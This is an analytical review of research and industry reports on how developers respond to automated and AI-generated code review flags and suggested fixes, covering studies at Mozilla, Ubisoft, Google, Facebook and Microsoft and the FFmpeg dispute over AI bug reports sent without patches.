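*Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice* (Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues, 2024) reports on 59 reviewers at Mozilla and the games company Ubisoft who used a tool built on GPT-4o during six weeks of normal work. The tool drafted comments on the code they were reviewing, and the reviewers decided which ones the code's author would see. They accepted 8.1% of the comments at Mozilla and 7.2% at Ubisoft, and marked another 14.6% and 20.5%, respectively, as valuable without accepting them.

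These reviewers were also selective. They accepted only about 5% of claims that the code would misbehave, which made up about four fifths of the comments, and about 18% of suggestions to reorganise the code. Judging and editing the comments took a median of 43 extra seconds per patch. The comments were text drafts with no edit to apply in one click, so the study is closer to a test of flags than of suggested fixes.

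At Ubisoft, authors revised their code after 74% of the AI comments that reviewers had accepted, compared with 73% of human comments. The rate for AI comments that reach authors directly is far lower. Reviewers may have picked out the good comments, or authors may have taken them more seriously because a colleague had put them forward. If the colleague's backing matters, a wrong fix does more harm when a reviewer approves it than when an AI reviewer suggests it alone.

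### Merge rates

Some studies measure success by whether a pull request is merged. Bouraffa and colleagues compared pull requests with and without human suggestions in 46 GitHub projects. Projects merged 76.2% of the 2,548 closed pull requests with suggestions and 65.7% of the 24,150 without. After adjusting for the size of the change, the number of comments and the author's role, suggestions were associated with a merge rate 11 percentage points higher and about 104 more hours to close.

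The suggestions may not have caused either difference. A reviewer who expects to reject a pull request has little reason to correct it line by line, so suggestions tend to go to work that is already likely to be merged. The pull request author's role mattered much more, and being a member of the organisation added 54 points compared with having no association with the project. All the factors together explained only about 9% of the variation in merging and 7% in time. Only 8% of the suggestions the researchers classified were meant to correct a defect. Most concerned improvements, documentation or style.

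*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests written by AI coding agents. Among those that received review comments but no formal approval or rejection, projects merged 45.2% of the ones reviewed only by AI and 68.4% of the ones reviewed only by people. The paper partly attributes the gap to noisy AI comments, because in 60% of the abandoned AI-reviewed pull requests, fewer than a third of the comments raised an important problem. But it didn't measure noise in the merged pull requests, so we can't tell whether the abandoned ones had noisier comments. Another explanation is that people don't bother to review pull requests they don't want, which leaves those with only AI reviews.

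*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) warns that the merge rate reveals little about quality once review becomes lenient or automated. The paper follows a company that ordered its developers to double their output with AI and, late in the study, began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Acceptance rates for suggested fixes have the same weakness. If a team lets a coding agent apply its AI reviewer's fixes, acceptance could approach 100% without anyone judging any of them.

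## Company reports, interviews and disputes about repair tools

The makers of static analysers have the longest records of how developers respond to suggested fixes. Google, for example, counts both the complaints about its analysers and the fixes that people apply. Such records mostly show what developers clicked, and interviews show what developers say they want. Neither usually shows whether a flag was correct, so the most useful cases are those where a developer's response shows what they thought of the flaw.

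### How Google tracks unhelpful flags

Google's platform Tricorder runs analysers on each code change and posts their findings as review comments. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) described the links on these comments. Reviewers could click "Please fix", and both reviewers and authors could click "Not useful". If the analyser supplied a fix, either person could open a preview that showed the edit as a diff. Only authors could use the "Apply fix" link, which appeared after the preview, so nobody could apply a fix before it had been on their screen.

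Google's engineers scored each analyser by its "not-useful rate":

N ÷ (N + P + A)

Google calculated a rate for each analyser from the numbers of clicks on "Not useful", "Please fix" and "Apply fix". An analyser whose rate reached 10% went on probation until its writer improved it, and Google might switch off one whose rate went above 25%. In late 2014, the rate for all analysers together was around 5%.

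Attaching fixes can lower this rate without changing anyone's opinion of the flags. Suppose an analyser without fixes collects 10 "Not useful" clicks and 60 "Please fix" clicks, a rate of 14%. Its writer then adds fixes, and authors apply them to 40 of the 60 findings that reviewers had asked them to fix. If the rate counts both the "Please fix" clicks and the clicks that apply a fix, as the formula implies, it drops to 10 out of 110, or 9%, and the analyser is safe.

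A "Not useful" click doesn't mean that a flag was false either. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes a check on a text-formatting function that accepts only the placeholder "%s". About once a week, somebody complained that the check had miscounted their placeholders. The check was right every time, because the programmer had used a placeholder that the function ignores. The engineers rewrote the message to say that only "%s" works, and the complaints stopped. A clearer message was enough to make people accept a true flag, which fits the idea that fixes help most when the flag is vague.

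The rate also leaves out everyone who didn't click. On an average day Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings, although the review tool hid most of them because they concerned lines the author hadn't changed. Reviewers clicked "Please fix" on 716 findings, and 48 received a "Not useful" click. Sadowski and colleagues couldn't measure how many findings developers looked at, and noted that people may ignore a finding they don't plan to fix. In *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues at Amazon argue that counting an analyser's recommendations rewards noisy rules, and that the share developers fix isn't an ideal measure either.

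Click data suggest that people may use fixes to understand flags. For Error Prone, Google's checker for Java bugs, fix previews rose and fell with "Please fix" clicks from week to week, while far fewer people clicked "Apply fix". Sadowski and colleagues suspected that code authors opened the preview to see what the reviewer was asking for, then changed the code in their own editors. This is a plausible guess based on weekly totals. If they are right, a fix nobody applied may still have helped somebody judge the flaw.

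### Patches that teams approved anyway

Google also sends teams patches for code that is already in use. Before the Error Prone team turns a check into a compiler error, it has to clear every existing violation. One program writes the fixes for the whole codebase, and another splits them by project and sends each set to the team that owns the code. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* reports that teams eventually approve all of these changes.

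In a survey, 57% of the developers who had received such a patch were happy to have it, 41% were neutral and 2% were unhappy. But participants considered only 21% of the issues found in existing code to be real problems, compared with 74% of the issues that had stopped their code from compiling. According to the article, this is because testing and review had already removed the serious errors from existing code.

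Teams approved every patch, although developers thought most of the underlying issues didn't matter. This may not have been rubber-stamping, because a small edit can be worth accepting to keep a rule consistent. Still, people can approve many fixes without agreeing that there was a flaw worth fixing, even when they have no complaint about the process.

An earlier campaign had the opposite result. In May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week on warnings from FindBugs, a Java analyser that offers few fixes. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746 of them, but the company fixed only 640. Engineers could agree that something was wrong with a click or a short report, but few did the work of repairing it. The difference between the campaigns can't be attributed to the suggested fixes alone, because the campaigns used different checks and a patch that clears the way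 for a compulsory rule is harder to ignore than a warning.

Some Google developers who regularly clean up their team's code no longer judge fixes one at a time. They can use a command-line tool to apply every fix from an analyser whose edits they understand and trust. This is reasonable for a static analyser, which usually makes the same kind of edit for the same pattern, so ten checked fixes are good evidence about the next hundred. A language model writes each fix afresh, so a run of good fixes is weaker evidence that the next one will be good.

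### Getafix at Facebook

Facebook's Getafix learns repairs from the ways people have fixed similar bugs. Bader, Scott and colleagues (2019) reported in *Getafix* on its use with Infer, the company's static analyser. Most of their detailed figures concern null dereferences, in which a program tries to use an object that may not exist and can crash. Getafix ranks its candidate repairs, applies the best one and reruns Infer. If the warning is gone, which happened in 84% of runs, the developer sees the fix.

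This check shows only that the fix removes Infer's warning. If Infer was wrong and the object always exists, adding a needless test for a missing object would also remove the warning. Getafix didn't run the project's tests, because the code might not yet be ready to pass them. Bader and colleagues relied on human reviewers to notice when a fix changed the program's behaviour in unwanted ways, such as making a function stop early.

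Over three months, developers dealt with about 250 null dereference warnings that came with a suggested fix. The last column of the table is an interpretation of their responses.

| What the developer did | Share | Did the developer think the flaw was real? |
|---|---|---|
| Applied the suggested fix | 42% | Can't tell |
| Wrote a custom fix | 19% | Probably |
| Wrote a fix that Getafix knew but had ranked lower | 10% | Probably |
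| Wrote a fix equivalent to the suggested one | 9% | Probably |
| Removed the code | 10% | Can't tell |
| Added an assertion | 10% | Probably not |

An assertion here is a line of code declaring that the object always exists. Bader and colleagues explain that developers add one when they are certain of this for reasons that Infer can't detect. In about 25 cases, developers therefore seem to have decided that the flag was spurious, even though it came with a finished fix. Some may only have wanted to silence the warning, which is one reason the engineers kept assertions out of Getafix's suggestions. Nobody checked how many of the 106 fixes that developers applied were also for flaws that didn't exist, and the 250 cases exclude warnings that developers ignored.

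In tests on past null dereference bugs, Getafix's top suggestion exactly matched the human repair less than 20% of the time, but developers accepted its fixes more often than that. Bader and colleagues attribute the difference to bugs having several acceptable repairs. That is surely part of the reason, but developers anchoring on the suggested fix would produce the same gap.

For two other kinds of warning, Bader and colleagues compared results with and without a suggested fix, which hardly anyone else has done in working code. Both kinds concern missing values where the code's declarations don't allow them. Showing a fix beside the warning raised the share of warnings that developers fixed by 4% for one kind and 12% for the other, or about 80 extra repairs a month in total. Developers also fixed the second kind about twice as fast when a fix was shown.

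These gains are small next to the acceptance rate, which was around 60% for both kinds of warning. If that rate covers all the warnings shown with a fix, developers applied about 60 fixes per 100 warnings, but at most 12 of those warnings would otherwise have gone unrepaired. Most of the accepted fixes replaced repairs people would have made anyway. That still saves work, though the doubled speed for one kind of warning is the only measurement supporting the paper's claim that Getafix saves developers' time. Bader and colleagues don't describe how they chose the warnings that came without fixes, and a higher fix rate could include more repairs of code that was already correct.

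### What developers say they want

Researchers who build repair tools have seldom asked developers about them. *Let's Talk With Developers, Not About Developers* (Winter, Nowack and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 260 studies of automatic program repair and found that only 17 included people, and one of those included a single developer. Of the 186 papers that introduced a new tool or technique, 34% contained a claim that it would help developers but no test with developers. The review also mentions a later survey by Noller and colleagues, in which most of the 103 participants were willing to review automatic patches. Tests, explanations and other evidence that a patch was correct might make them trust it more.

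The best-known interviews about static analysis come from Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*. They talked to 16 professional developers and four graduate students with industry experience, and watched most of them use an analyser. All but one complained that the tools didn't explain problems well enough. The most common difficulty was that fixes were missing or badly designed. One participant argued that a tool that can find an error "should be able to tell me how to fix it".

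Most participants wanted to see a fix before applying it, often as an explanation. Some suggested a diff of the old and new code. One proposed a dialog with three choices: apply the whole fix, apply none of it, or go through it step by step and keep the good parts. Others were wary. One had cleaned up after automatic edits before and preferred find and replace, another worried that a fix might change what the code did, and a third thought a good error message was enough.

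The interviews probably overstate the demand for fixes. Johnson and colleagues asked directly about fixes only when a participant had already praised them, wanted more help from the tool or didn't know how to repair the defect in front of them. People who were content to write their own repairs were less likely to be asked. Johnson and colleagues also didn't test whether the previews participants wanted would help anyone catch a wrong fix.

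Three years later, some of the same researchers argued in *From Quick Fixes to Slow Fixes* (Barik, Song and colleagues, 2016) that one-click fixes get in the way of considering alternatives. They inspected 131 of the defect patterns that FindBugs detects and found that 80 (61%) had more than one plausible repair. A programmer who applies a one-click fix and dislikes part of it has to undo it and try another, or edit the result by hand. Their tool, FixBugs, lets people switch between suggestions, drag pieces of the repair to other places and edit the code as they go.

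They compared it with ordinary one-click fixes and with repairing by hand. Twelve graduate students each did 18 short tasks, six with each method. FindBugs had already flagged the defect in every task, so the study comes close to comparing flags with and without fixes.

| Method | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 38 of 72 | 112 seconds |
| One-click fix | 69 of 69 | 66 seconds |
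| FixBugs | 72 of 72 | 54 seconds |

Students who worked by hand usually had three minutes per task, and many of their failures were due to this time limit. Every flag marked a real defect, and Barik and colleagues wrote the one-click fixes themselves because FindBugs had none for them. The experiment therefore shows how much faster people work with a good fix, but not how they respond to a bad one.

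The FixBugs study only partly supports the argument that one-click fixes lead people to consider fewer alternatives. Students fixed one of the three defects clearly faster with FixBugs than with one-click fixes. The instructions for that defect specified which errors the code should handle itself and which it should pass on, so a standard fix often needed changes. The two tools did not differ significantly in speed on the other two defects. Students preferred FixBugs, but the researchers had labelled it "Version 2", so the students could easily have guessed whose tool it was. The researchers did not measure whether people with one-click fixes thought of fewer alternatives or chose worse repairs.

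Developers can struggle to choose between several suggested fixes for a flaw if the tool doesn't explain the advantages and drawbacks of each. Dark Reading's *What Drives A Developer To Use Security Tools* describes a study in which this happened to ten developers using a security analyser.

### Professionals and an AI security tool

In *Closing the Gap*, Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues watched 17 Microsoft developers try an AI security tool, DeepVulGuard, on projects they were working on. Each session lasted about half an hour, and the researchers then asked the developers what they thought. The developers had a median of 11 years' experience, and more than half had expertise in building static analysers.

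DeepVulGuard showed developers an alert with an explanation and generated a fix only if they asked for one. The fix appeared as a diff with buttons to accept or reject it. Developers received 170 alerts and generated 50 fixes, so they saw fixes for at most about 30% of the alerts. Showing fixes only on request lets people judge a flaw before a suggested fix influences them.

In testing on a benchmark of known security flaws, 80% of the tool's alerts were correct, but on the developers' own projects Biolo and colleagues counted only 18% as useful. The tool often analyzed a piece of code without its surroundings, so it couldn't detect, for example, that another part of the program had already dealt with the danger.

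The tool's fixes performed poorly in testing and in developers' own projects. It correctly repaired 3 of 24 benchmark flaws. Another two repairs worked but broke other tests, and the remaining 19 either were inserted into the file incorrectly or didn't compile. Some of the fixes that developers couldn't use would have worked but didn't follow the project's conventions. The tool wrote each fix by giving GPT-4 the code and the alert and asking for a corrected version, so a false alert could easily get a fix too.

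Even so, 59% of the developers said they were interested in using the tool again. Many of their complaints were about having to start each scan themselves, and they liked the idea of steering a fix by chatting with the model. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models would write more usable fixes. The lack of context is harder to dismiss, because without information about what the rest of the program guarantees, a model can write a well-made fix for a flaw that doesn't exist.

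### FFmpeg and the reports without patches

In 2025, volunteers who maintain FFmpeg, a widely used program for converting and playing video, complained about flags that arrived without fixes. In early August, Google announced that Big Sleep, its AI agent for finding security flaws, had found about 20 in open-source projects, including FFmpeg. PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that Google sent FFmpeg some of its reports in August and September, mostly of low or medium severity and without ready-made patches.

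The volunteers were already busy. In an August message to the project's mailing list, the FFmpeg developer Niedermayer (2025) counted 17 open security problems and 57 open issues of all kinds from OSS-Fuzz, an automated testing service for open-source programs. Niedermayer wrote that the rate of new issues seemed to be rising and that there were now also fully AI-generated reports from Big Sleep. The message gave the stream of security work as one reason the next release was late.

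The argument became public over a bug that affected the first 10 to 20 frames of video from the 1995 game *Rebel Assault II*. FFmpeg's developers quickly wrote a patch, but It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* reports that they called the finding "CVE slop", after the public catalogue of security flaws. They asked whether trillion-dollar companies should use AI to search volunteers' code for flaws without supplying fixes. Google's disclosure rules added to the pressure. According to the news summary in WLUG's *FFmpeg To Google*, the company makes a report public within a week and starts a 90-day countdown to full disclosure, whether or not a patch exists.

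There is a good case for sending reports without patches, because attackers may find a flaw whether or not the person reporting it can repair it. The people who maintain the code also usually know better than an outsider how to change it, and TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* shows how quickly they could do so in this case. The volunteers object to being left with the work. A company can produce reports much faster than a few unpaid people can repair the flaws, and a public deadline makes a minor bug in a 30-year-old game urgent.

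Nobody in these accounts denied that the bug was real, so the dispute is about labour, not about whether fixes make flaws easier to judge. Reports from automatic testing also come with a file that triggers the problem, so someone who can run the file and watch the program fail doesn't need a patch to confirm the flaw. Niedermayer asked volunteers to search the mailing list for the file's name before starting a repair, to avoid duplicating work.

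Whether a patch saves work depends on how often it is usable. Suppose a maintainer would take *w* minutes to write a repair and *r* minutes to check one that somebody else has written, and that a share *p* of the supplied patches are good enough to use. Without a patch the repair costs *w*. With one it costs *r* for the check, plus *w* again in the cases where the patch is no good, so the average is *r* + (1 − *p*) × *w*. The patch saves time only if

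p × w > r

Suppose a maintainer takes 60 minutes to write a patch and 20 to check a suggested one. Suggestions then save time only if more than a third are usable. If 25% are usable, as in the Microsoft study, the maintainer would spend an average of 65 minutes per patch. At Getafix's 42% acceptance rate, the average would be about 55. Checking does take time in practice, as Meta's reviewers spent longer on changes when the tool showed them fixes that someone else would apply.

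The calculation overstates the benefit of patches in two ways. It assumes that the maintainer recognises a bad patch, but the harm from a deceptive one that the maintainer accepts far outweighs the time it saved. It also assumes that the flaw is real. A patch for a spurious report saves no time, and the maintainer has to read extra code before finding out that there is nothing to repair. Volunteers who receive many doubtful reports might therefore gain more from a file that makes the program fail than from a patch.
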